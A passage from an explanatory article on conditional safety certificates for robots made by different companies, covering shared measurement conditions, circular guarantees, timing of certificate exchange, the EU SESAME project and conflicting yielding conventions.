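This approach keeps designs confidential, but the companies still need to agree on a common language. A promise to brake at 2 m/s² is of little use if one company measured the braking on a dry floor and the other assumes the promise also applies to a wet one. The certificates must state such conditions, and the robots need a way to check them.

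Developers also have to avoid circular guarantees. Suppose robot A is guaranteed to brake if B brakes, and B is guaranteed to brake if A brakes. The demands and guarantees match, but both guarantees still hold if neither robot brakes and they collide. At least one robot has to be guaranteed to brake without waiting for the other, for example as soon as the gap between them falls below a certain distance.

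The robots must also finish exchanging certificates before the gap between them falls below 3.61 metres, because A cannot return to the more cautious guarantee at shorter distances. The gap shrinks by 4 metres every second, so an exchange that takes a quarter of a second shortens it by a metre. If B discovers a fault in its brakes and withdraws its guarantee when the robots are only 3 metres apart, A is already too close to return to the more cautious guarantee.

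In 2021, *WAP* still described conditional safety certificates as too immature to cover all aspects of a system's dependability. The EU-funded SESAME project has since developed digital models that accompany robots from design to operation. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, these models describe hazards, their causes and effects, and possible corrective actions. Engineers can verify the models during design, and robots can evaluate them while working. The project also combined the models with conditional safety certificates on a platform for several drones.

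Certificates could also help with conflicting conventions if developers include the conventions in them. The certificate of a robot that yields to the left could require other robots to do the same. If that robot met one that yields to the right, the certificates would reveal the mismatch before the robots reached the crossing, whereas a test against a badly chosen seed might never reveal it. The robots would then need a behaviour that is safe without agreement, such as stopping. In a narrow aisle, both might have to wait until a person or a central traffic controller decides which one should reverse.
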